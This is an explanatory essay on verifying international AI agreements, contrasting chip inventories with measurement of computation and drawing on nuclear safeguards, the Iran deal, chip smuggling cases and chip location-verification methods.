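# Counting AI chips or verifying computations: stock and flow in the verification of AI agreements

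## Chips, computation and what a verifier needs to know

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. In proposals for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), verification often starts with hardware, because developing the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, and chips are physical objects that an inspector can find and count. How useful the count is depends on what the agreement forbids, since the same chips can do permitted work one month and forbidden work the next.

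Suppose two companies each hold 10,000 chips of the same type. One runs an existing model for paying customers, while the other trains a new model that the agreement bans. An inspector who checks every serial number will record the same number and type of chips at both companies. If the second company finishes training and switches to serving customers before the inspector arrives, the inspector will also find both companies using their chips for the same activity.

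*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a proposed agreement under which chips known to the inspectors may run existing models but may not do large-scale training. It also gives a reason to expect cheating on those chips. A violator might run small experiments on secret hardware, but large training runs need a great deal of computing power, and the monitored sites have most of it.

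### The hardware and its work

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the computation that produces or changes the weights. Chips run examples through the network, measure the error and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this thousands or millions of times. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers in bulk. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for that arithmetic, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual example.

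A cluster is a group of AI chips with fast links between them, so that they can work on one job. A data centre is a building that may house several clusters. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described large training runs as the joint work of hundreds or thousands of accelerators over weeks or months, and noted that inference needs far less bandwidth between chips. Chips without fast links are poorly suited to large training runs, so an inspector can treat the lack of such links as weak evidence that a cluster isn't used for training. Fast links don't show that a cluster is used for training, because it could also be running inference for customers.

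Training and inference also overlap more than the two companies suggest. Developers increasingly train new models on text written by existing ones, so some inference is a stage of training. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore consider the label "training" or "inference" alone too coarse for most of the rules they have in mind, which concern the particular models, data and code involved.

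They consider only large-scale work, meaning roughly what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. The cut-off is deliberately loose, partly because a slightly smaller cluster can do the same job in slightly more time. One reason not to set it very low is that 100 high-end gaming processors, which anyone can buy, have by their count the computing power of 33 H100s. A regime that policed the use of a few dozen AI chips would therefore have to account for gaming computers as well.

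### Stock, flow and the arithmetic between them

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains the difference using the example of a customer who rents computing power from a cloud provider. FLOP measure how much work the customer has done over a period, and FLOP/s measure the capacity available to the customer at a given moment.

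A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment. Here it is the AI chips that an operator (the party under inspection) holds, or their combined peak rate in FLOP/s. A flow is a quantity that accumulates over a period, here the computation those chips perform, in FLOP. One identity connects them:

**computation (FLOP) = number of chips × peak rate per chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)**

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the work achieves. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes the peak rate as a theoretical ceiling. Utilisation is always below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

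Baker and colleagues put the peak rate of an H100 at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The chip reaches that rate with 8-bit numbers, and about half of it with the more precise 16-bit numbers common in training, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a convenient round figure. If each of the two companies holds 10,000 H100s and runs them for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, each performs 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company with 2,500 chips would reach the same total in 360 days.

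An inventory provides only the first two terms, the number of chips and the peak rate for their type. Utilisation and time depend on what the operator did. An inventory of 10,000 H100s is therefore consistent with any amount of computation over the 90 days, from zero if the chips sat idle to a ceiling of about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Avellar and Grunewald would get utilisation and time for cloud customers from the provider's allocation logs, billing records and usage data. Where nobody has measured utilisation, they would assume a default value or infer it from power consumption. Operators hold most of these activity records, and checking them is a different job from checking serial numbers.

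In the example, both companies performed 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but only one did so legally, so measuring the flow is not enough to tell them apart. A verifier (the party that does the checking) may therefore need to know what hardware exists, how much computation it performed, and what that computation was.

Which of them matters depends partly on how the agreement states its limits. As *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes, the parties can specify a limit as total computation in FLOP or as processing speed in FLOP/s. An ownership cap limits the computing power an actor may hold, however the actor uses it, so it is naturally stated in FLOP/s. A training threshold is an amount of FLOP above which a rule bans a training run or requires the developer to report it or accept monitoring. An operator can cross this threshold by letting a run continue, without acquiring any new chips.

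### Two meanings of "flow"

The phrase "stock and flow" already had a different use in this field. *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes what it calls stock and flow accounting of compute. Owners would declare to a regulator, in real time, who possesses each uniquely numbered chip, and would face penalties for undeclared or unauthorized transfers. The post discusses the registration of firearms, cars, real estate and nuclear material as possible precedents.

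"Flow" in that sense means chips changing hands. It helps to call these movements transfers and keep "flow" for computation over time, because a regulator could know about every transfer and nothing about the computation. Similarly, a car register lists each car's owner and every sale, but not where the car has been driven. A complete record of transfers is a way of keeping the stock count up to date, since the chips an operator holds today are those it held last year plus arrivals minus departures.

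### Four checks

Baker and colleagues set out what a verifier would have to establish. They adapted their account from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities and checks whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. In the AI version, an operator declares which large clusters it owns (a stock) and how it uses them (a flow). Checking both declarations takes four steps, and the company with the banned model could try to cheat at any of them.

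| Check | What the verifier has to establish | How the company could cheat | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The operator describes its declared work truthfully | It reports the training run as customer service | Flow |
| 1.B | The declared work has the properties that the rules require | It reports the run openly and hopes that nobody notices the model falls under the ban | Flow (its content) |
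| 2.A | Declared clusters do no large-scale work beyond what the operator declares | It reports its customer service accurately and leaves the training run out | Flow |
| 2.B | The operator has no large cluster that it has not declared | It trains the model in a data centre unknown to the verifier | Stock |

If all four claims hold, every large-scale use of AI chips complies with the rules. A chip inventory directly helps only with check 2.B, and even there a list of the chips at declared sites isn't enough, because the verifier has to show that there are no others. The verifier therefore has to look for extra clusters inside known data centres and for unreported sites. Baker and colleagues say that a declaration of holdings plus check 2.B is enough to verify an ownership cap. Verifying rules about use generally requires more.

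Checking the flow of computation still depends on knowing the stock of chips. To find out whether an operator has left work out of its declaration under 2.A, the verifier has to know how much work the cluster could have done, which starts from the number of chip-hours available (one chip for one hour). Compute accounting checks that the declared work explains nearly all of those chip-hours, so its result will be wrong if the chip count is wrong. Even if the declared work explains nearly all the chip-hours at every declared cluster, that is of little use if the company did its training somewhere else.

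Baker and colleagues conclude that the whole system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest check, because a violator needs to evade only one check and will pick the one least likely to catch it. This seems right for a single large violation. It is less reliable when a violator splits hidden work between a declared cluster and a secret one, keeping each part below the size that would count as large-scale. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at, say, half the amount that the agreement as a whole treats as large.

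Engineers can work on one check without solving the others. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) adopts the same division and proposes a way to collect raw evidence of a cluster's activity from the data that enters and leaves it. That evidence would support checks 1.A and 1.B, but the paper leaves judging whether the work complies to a later stage. It also doesn't cover hidden chips, so finding them would require a separate effort.

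### Where the question came from

In March 2023, Shavit wrote that even a government that knows of every relevant facility cannot easily tell from outside whether a beneficial or a harmful model is being trained, because training either one requires the same hardware and differs at most in the code and the data. He worried that governments in that position would restrict the hardware itself, which also affects harmless users. The United States had already restricted sales of high-performance chips to China in October 2022, partly out of concern that they might contribute to weapons or human rights abuses. Shavit proposed instead that chips log traces of their work, which inspectors could compare with the operator's training records.

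Shavit compared the situation with uranium enrichment, in which the same types of centrifuge that produce reactor fuel can produce weapons material if run for longer and in a different configuration. A companion work, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), examined how inspectors handle this problem. States declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and inspectors check these declarations by measurement, a practice known as material accounting. Baker was cautiously optimistic that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, provided that someone first developed secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the operator's secrets.

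The comparison with uranium is weakest where counting the stock of chips doesn't reveal the flow of computation. Enriched uranium stays enriched, so an inspector who arrives six months late can still weigh it and analyse a sample. The lasting product of a training run is a file of weights, which is small and which, as Shavit pointed out, its holder can copy undetectably. The chips look the same as before. Baker and colleagues accordingly describe a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining its use.

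### Why governments face it in late 2026

American export policy has recently faced a similar difficulty. For years the controls applied to chips crossing borders, so a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip might still rent time on one in a third country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access, which it presents as bringing such access into line with the controls on physical shipment (BIS, 2026).

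The rule requires a licence where a data centre gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak rate multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. The rule limits capacity but not accumulated FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a customer just under the limit could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year and twice as much in two.

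Compliance depends on how chips are used as well as on the hardware itself. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can come under the licence requirement if the data centre later starts renting their capacity to a covered company, even though the chip inventory doesn't change. The rule relies on records of who owns and controls the customers, which can show who had access to the chips but not what they computed. Before the rule came out, Avellar and Grunewald argued that methods developed for export controls could later help to monitor international agreements, so these gaps may matter beyond trade policy.

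The United States and China have so far made commitments on AI with few ways to check them. In September 2026, the two governments discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating when VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) appeared in mid-November. At their meeting in Shenzhen that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work in practice. The commitment is about how armed forces use their AI systems, so a complete list of both countries' chips would not help an inspector determine whether they are keeping it.

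## How nuclear inspectors account for material and for plant capacity

In safeguards, the IAEA inspections behind the four checks, inspectors have to both count material and find out what a plant did between their visits. According to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, inspectors under the standard agreement look for declared material that has gone missing, for undeclared production or processing at declared plants, and for undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. Looking for missing material checks the stock, while looking for undeclared production at a declared plant checks the flow and is the nuclear counterpart of check 2.A.

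### The material balance

The operator of a nuclear site divides it into material balance areas and measures what enters and leaves each one. At intervals, often once a year, the operator also measures everything inside. The calculation resembles a shop's stocktaking:

**MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory**

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. The first three terms give the amount that should be present according to the books, and the last is the amount staff measured. "Receipts" covers every increase, including plutonium a reactor has produced, and "shipments" covers every decrease, including radioactive decay and measured waste. Inspectors then check the operator's figures against their own measurements.

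Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg. According to its records, 140 kg should remain. If staff find only 137 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. Someone may have stolen it, but it may also be stuck in pipes and filters (inspectors call this hold-up), or the scales may be slightly wrong.

Suppose a cleaning crew recovers the 3 kg the following year. The plant opens with 137 kg, receives 400 kg, ships 400 kg and closes with 140 kg, so MUF is minus 3 kg and the plant appears to have gained plutonium. MUF over the two years totals zero. An error in one closing inventory cancels out because the same figure opens the next period. The correction can take a long time, since some hold-up comes out only when workers dismantle the plant. Inspectors also track the running total of MUF, and a theft stays in it because the stolen plutonium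 doesn't come back.

A MUF of 3 kg is more worrying the more accurately the plant can measure. The operator combines the uncertainties of all four terms into a standard deviation for MUF, which inspectors use to judge whether ordinary measurement error could explain the difference.

This problem arises mainly with bulk material such as liquids, powders and gases. For identifiable pieces, such as the fuel assemblies at most reactors, MUF should be exactly zero according to the glossary, and any other result calls for an investigation. Chips are also identifiable pieces, so a chip inventory should balance exactly, but any estimate of the work the chips performed will have an error, as measurements of bulk material do.

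*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a "Hardware Inventory Report", an AI version of the itemised list that nuclear operators submit. It would list all the hardware in use at a data centre, including chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such reports. Even if one did, the report would cover only the inventory terms of a balance.

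An operator can also falsify a count. The glossary's examples include overstating shipments, borrowing material from another site while the inspectors are present, and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. All three would work with chips. Nuclear inspectors respond with seals and cameras, which let them rely on an earlier count as long as nobody has broken the seal.

Even a material balance that shows no discrepancy covers only declared material. Baker recounts that the earlier safeguards system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and that Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model for additional agreements that give inspectors wider access. Baker found no known major failure in states that had accepted both the standard agreement and the additional one.

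### Significant quantities and deadlines

Inspectors can't account for every gram, so they need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the uranium is uranium-235, it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

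Inspectors also need to know how quickly they must detect a loss. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon components, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA based its target times for detection on these estimates. The targets applied to states where inspectors had not yet concluded that there were no secret nuclear activities.

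| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon components | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium separated from spent fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

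The 2022 edition keeps the same quantities and conversion times, and describes detection time as a planning tool for deciding how often to inspect. In both editions, the deadline depends on how much work it would take to turn the material into a weapon. The deadline for low-enriched uranium is a year because a state would still have to enrich it further.

### Measurement error at a large plant

The significant quantity is a fixed weight, but measurement error grows with the amount of material passing through a plant. Inspectors may therefore be able to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium at a small plant but not at a large one with equally good instruments.

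Reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate the plutonium, are the hardest case. The IAEA expects a plutonium balance at such a plant to have an uncertainty of 1% (one standard deviation). CNIC's *Data*, a Japanese campaign group's account of the country's plutonium as of 2004, reports that the plant at Tokai separated 259 kg that year. One per cent of that is about 2.6 kg, or about a third of a significant quantity.

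The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan is far larger. It is planned to process spent fuel containing 800 tonnes of uranium a year, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, a paper from the companies Orano Federal Services and Japan Nuclear Fuel Ltd. Plutonium makes up roughly 1% of such fuel, or about 8 tonnes a year. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) used the same figure, while the anti-nuclear group WISE put it at about 9 tonnes. These figures assume full capacity, and the owner had postponed the plant's start 19 times by about 2013.

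One per cent of 8 tonnes is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect from an annual balance is larger than that. The 2001 glossary gives a false alarm rate of 5% or less and a "high" detection probability of 90%. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, a loss must be about 2.9 standard deviations to be detected with 90% probability at a 5% false alarm rate. With a standard deviation of 80 kg, that would be about 234 kg at Rokkasho, or 29 significant quantities.

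That calculation probably overstates the error at a modern plant, because the 1% figure comes from operating experience in the 1970s. But the error would have to fall tenfold before even one standard deviation matched a single significant quantity. PNNL, an American national laboratory, notes that the Barnwell plant, which the United States had built by the late 1970s, already made the IAEA's detection goals hard to meet because of its throughput and the limits of measurement.

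Closing the balance more often helps. In a single month Rokkasho would handle about 670 kg of plutonium, and 1% of that is less than one significant quantity. But the operator can't empty a working plant every month, so it would have to estimate some of the material still inside the equipment. More frequent balances are also better at catching a sudden large theft than a slow one. If a scale reads slightly high every month, its errors add up instead of cancelling, and they could hide a slow theft. CNIC notes that even if the MUF in each annual balance is below one significant quantity, the total can exceed it after several years.

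According to CNIC, the Japanese government replied that inspectors also rely on seals and surveillance. This fairly answers the claim that material could leave unnoticed, but it implies that the material balance alone is not enough at this scale. Declared AI clusters will have a similar problem, because a small percentage error in a very large number of chip-hours can be enough to hide a training run.

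### Capacity and separative work

A material balance covers the material that passes through a plant, but inspectors also care about what the plant could do with it. An enrichment plant spins uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, for reactor fuel or for weapons.

Engineers measure their output as separative work, in separative work units (SWU). It captures how much sorting of isotopes the plant has done, which depends on both the amount of uranium and how far the plant enriches it:

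**separative work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))**

F, P and T are the masses in kilograms of the feed, the enriched product and the depleted leftovers, or tails. The lower-case letters are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. One significant quantity at 90% enrichment is 27.8 kg of uranium. Producing this from natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235), with tails of 0.3%, takes about 6.1 tonnes of feed and 5,400 SWU.

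The capacity of a plant is a rate, and the work it does accumulates over time:

**separative work = number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year × years of operation**

This has the same form as the identity for computation, with centrifuges in place of chips and SWU per year in place of FLOP/s. Counting centrifuges gives an upper limit on the work a plant did, just as counting chips does for a data centre.

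That upper limit isn't very reassuring at a large commercial plant. A plant with a capacity of one million SWU a year could produce a significant quantity with about half a per cent of its annual output. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* warns that the size of such plants could tempt a state to divert a small fraction of their capacity to making highly enriched uranium.

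Reactors raise the same question, since an operator could place undeclared uranium in one and remove plutonium later. The IAEA requires operating records to include the total heat a reactor has produced over a period. Inspectors can use this record of flow to calculate how much plutonium should have formed, and check the operator's declared stock against the result.

### The two limits in the Iran deal

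The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran and six other countries concluded in 2015, limited both capacity and material. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest type. For fifteen years, it could keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, at an enrichment of at most 3.67%.

A rough calculation shows why the deal needed both. If each IR-1 does one SWU a year, which is slightly generous, the permitted centrifuges do 5,060 SWU a year. The times below don't include rearranging the centrifuges or making metal.

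| Starting material | Separative work for one significant quantity | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | about 5,400 SWU | 13 months |
| The permitted 300 kg at 3.67%, then natural uranium | about 4,400 SWU | 10½ months |
| 1,240 kg at 3.67% | about 1,500 SWU | 3½ months |

The number of centrifuges is the same in every row. The time falls because the plant has already done part of the separative work when it starts from enriched uranium. A limit on centrifuges alone would have let Iran legally build up low-enriched uranium for years and then enrich it to weapons grade in a few months. If only the stockpile had been limited, Iran could have installed enough centrifuges to reach weapons grade quickly even from natural uranium.

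The stockpile limit also gave inspectors evidence about flow. At full capacity, the permitted centrifuges would have produced 300 kg of the gas in about ten weeks. Iran therefore had to sell or dilute the excess, or stop producing it, and inspectors could check what remained by weighing it. The deal also allowed instruments that measured enrichment continuously.

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran exceeded the 300 kg limit in July 2019, which the IAEA confirmed, and later enriched uranium to 60%. In February 2021 it stopped the additional monitoring that the deal required. The IAEA could still measure uranium at declared plants, but it lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and said it could not reconstruct the missing record. Israel and the United States struck the enrichment sites, including Natanz and Fordow, in June 2025.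 United Nations sanctions returned that September, and in October Iran declared that the deal's restrictions had ended.

The deal collapsed for political reasons, so its end is weak evidence about whether the two limits were well designed. The lost centrifuge record is more relevant to AI. Inspectors could return to a known store of uranium and measure it again, but they had no comparable way to reconstruct what had been manufactured during several years without observation.

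### Comparing training with enrichment

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI training with uranium enrichment. Their diagram matches chip production with the mining and milling that produce uranium concentrate. It matches training, which uses the chips to produce a model, with enrichment, which turns the concentrate into low- or highly enriched uranium. They find the analogy encouraging because governments have more or less managed the risks of enrichment for decades.

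In a more accurate version of the analogy, given in a footnote, Sastry and colleagues compare a single chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant, because chips do the processing and data is the material they process. The difference matters for stock and flow because an enrichment plant takes in uranium, all of which has to end up somewhere. If Iran had secretly made one significant quantity from natural uranium, about 6 tonnes of feed would have gone missing from a store, and Iran would have had to hide about 6 tonnes of depleted uranium as well as the product. An inspector could notice any of the three, and some of this evidence would last for years.

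Training doesn't use up AI chips, just as enrichment doesn't use up centrifuges. Counting centrifuges doesn't show what they enriched. Nuclear inspectors can find that out by measuring uranium, but AI inspectors have no equivalent substance to measure.

A model's weights are the nearest thing to a product, but a material balance wouldn't work for them. When a plant ships 10 kg of plutonium, its inventory falls by 10 kg, whereas a company can easily send someone a copy of its weights and keep the original. It can also delete the only copy that an inspector knows about. An inspector can learn something important by finding the file, but very little by failing to find it.

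Sastry and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they say they see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights. Nuclear weapon designs can also be copied, but history suggests that a design is often not enough without the material. By contrast, someone with moderate expertise can run released weights with far less computing power than it took to train them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) treats copying as one of several reasons to reject the analogy altogether. Copying alone doesn't require that, because an ownership cap on chips is still quite similar to the limit of 5,060 centrifuges, and an inspector could verify it in a similar way. But AI lacks a good equivalent of the 300 kg limit, which capped the accumulated results of past work.

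The timing of measurements also differs. The glossary provides for corrections to a nuclear account when an operator finds a mistake or obtains a better measurement, so later work can fill a gap. If nobody recorded what chips did for a month, counting the chips again won't recover that information. In this respect, training is more like a nuclear test, which sensors have to detect when it happens, than a store of plutonium. An inspector who arrives later can still learn something from the operator's logs or saved weights, but has to consider whether the operator has altered or withheld them.

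## Counting chips and working out what they could compute

To build an inventory of AI chips, a verifier needs a list of them, a way to check that the listed chips exist, and some assurance that no chips are missing from the list. Checking that listed chips exist is much easier than finding unlisted ones.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest locating the chips at a starting date, through declarations and inspections or by watching the factories, and then keeping them under observation. They would track chips rather than search for data centres because the chips all come from a narrow supply chain, while secret data centres may be hard to find and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

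### Drawing up the list

Declarations from a few companies would cover most of the world's stock. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But the companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. A list sorted by owner would therefore show hardly any chips for two of the largest AI developers.

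Governments don't yet collect the data needed for such a list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's licence applications and export filings record cumulative shipments, which can differ from what a site holds today. American record-keeping rules don't generally require inventory logs, except from a group of pre-approved foreign data centres, which must keep logs and report to BIS twice a year.

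A verifier could check declarations against production records, since few factories can make advanced chips. This works only if the factory knows its real customers. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, and the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from it. TSMC presumably knew how many chips it had made, but not where they would end up.

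Sales records have the same weakness at each later step. Some customers buy from Nvidia, others from server makers, and others from resellers supplied by a handful of large distributors. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every chip, so they would trace a random sample through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. Documents can be forged, and even accurate ones may mislead. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* describes RiCloud AI, a San Jose data centre company whose purchases count as American sales although its parent is Chinese. CBS News also found that some Chinese-owned firms in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

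Estimates of chip smuggling start from reported cases. One table in Epoch AI's work on smuggling lists cases that add up to about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Some chips probably appear in reports of both diversion and resale, which would make this total too high, but leaving out unreported cases makes it too low. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates sanctions violations, says its own findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips, because it counted only those mentioned in trade data and in six months of government records.

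### Checking that the listed chips exist

An inspector can check a site's declared chips by looking at a random sample. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips and 2% of them are somewhere else. If the inspector picks 150 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is about 95%. A site with a million chips would need a sample of about the same size. This method assumes that the inspector can recognise a real chip, and it can't reveal chips that were never declared.

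Avellar and Grunewald rate the main methods for their use in export controls:

| Method | What it can establish | How someone could defeat it | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | The paperwork for a shipment is consistent | Forged papers, hidden ownership | Low |
| On-site inspection | The sampled chips are present | Dummy servers, false labels | High |
| Live video from the site | Equipment with the right labels appears on camera | Staged rooms, synthetic video | Medium |
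| Short-notice return of random chips | The chip was close enough to arrive in time | Swapped serial numbers, replicas | High |
| Timing a chip's replies | A running chip is within some distance of a known server | Stolen keys, compromised servers | High |

On-site inspection deserves its rating only if inspectors test the equipment. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a site with non-working replica servers and put the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers on them, while the real servers were already in China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that equipment works and look for tampered labels. A stronger test would be attestation, in which a running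 chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

For random returns, the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office. The short deadline would make it hard to fetch the chip from another country first. Data centres already replace failed chips, so they have staff and procedures for removing one. The embassies would need secure storage and people who can tell a real chip from a replica, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

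Location checks by timing are quicker to repeat. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with its authenticated identity. Grunewald told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that the chip can be no further away than a signal could have travelled in the time the reply took. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has gone at most 3,000 km there and back, and the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the maximum distance to about 1,000 km. A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be far away or its traffic may have taken an indirect route.

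If the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds, an operator with a faster private cable could fool the timing check. If someone extracts a chip's key, another machine can answer for it from the place where the chip is supposed to be. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead of by a key. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests. Timing also can't find chips in a warehouse or on a ship, because a chip can reply only when it is installed and connected.

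CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy research group at Georgetown University, compares the options by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It concludes that the most robust and feasible combination is timing checks with physical inspections to follow up leads. CSET ranks timing above mailing chips in, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods highly. Repeatability may explain part of the difference, since a server can query thousands of chips every day but an embassy can't receive that many.

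CSET also says that location checks have significant shortcomings that have had too little attention. It presents the checks mainly as a way to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, which is a more modest aim than proving that an inventory is complete. CSET would make one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it changes hands, and have a certified third party run the servers. The cost doesn't look prohibitive. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers.

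### Comparing the count with the power supply

Inspectors can check a declared chip count without relying on serial numbers by measuring how much electricity the site uses. An H100 draws at most about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to about 70 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the draw of a whole data centre at roughly twice that of its chips, because of cooling, networking and other equipment. A site with 100,000 declared H100s should peak at around 140 megawatts. If it regularly draws 200 megawatts, inspectors have good reason to ask what is using the other 60.

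The multiplier of two is approximate. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, reporting on Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, gives 29.6 gigawatts for the world's AI data centres in late 2025, of which the chips used 11.8, a ratio of 2.5. At this ratio, the same declared chips could account for 175 megawatts, and the difference of 35 megawatts could power at least 20,000 more H100s. Inspectors could reduce the problem by metering the chip racks separately from the cooling.

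They also have to know which chips are inside. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing power from its disclosed electricity capacity and the specifications and sales mix of Nvidia's chips. For the end of 2025, they converted 1.9 gigawatts into the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Their figures imply that OpenAI needed about 1,900 watts for each H100's worth of computing power at the end of 2023 and about 1,100 two years later, as newer chips replaced older ones. An operator who declared old chips and installed new ones could therefore gain a lot of computing power without using more electricity.

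Unexpectedly high power consumption is evidence of extra hardware, but low consumption isn't evidence that there is none, because chips use much less power when idle and none when switched off.

### How many chips there are

Different kinds of chip can be added up in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's computing power as a multiple of one H100's. Epoch AI calculates this by dividing the chip's peak speed in 8-bit calculations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

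Business Today reports that the Stanford index put the world's stock of AI chips at 17.1 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. In August, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues gave a figure of about 20 million AI chips in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, crediting it to Epoch AI. They don't say whether these are physical chips or H100-equivalents, which matters because most new chips are considerably faster than an H100. Such figures also date quickly. The stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and another year at that rate would turn 17.1 million into about 44 million.

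Nobody has counted these chips individually. For Nvidia, Epoch AI splits the company's AI hardware revenue between chip models, then divides by estimated prices. The results can be checked against Nvidia's disclosures. Its chief executive said that the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell-generation chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch's method gives 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, it gives 4.3 million against a disclosed 4 million. These are good results for an estimate from public accounts, but the shortfall in Blackwells alone is 460,000 chips. Epoch's researchers are also more confident about Nvidia than about any other company. Most of their 90% intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

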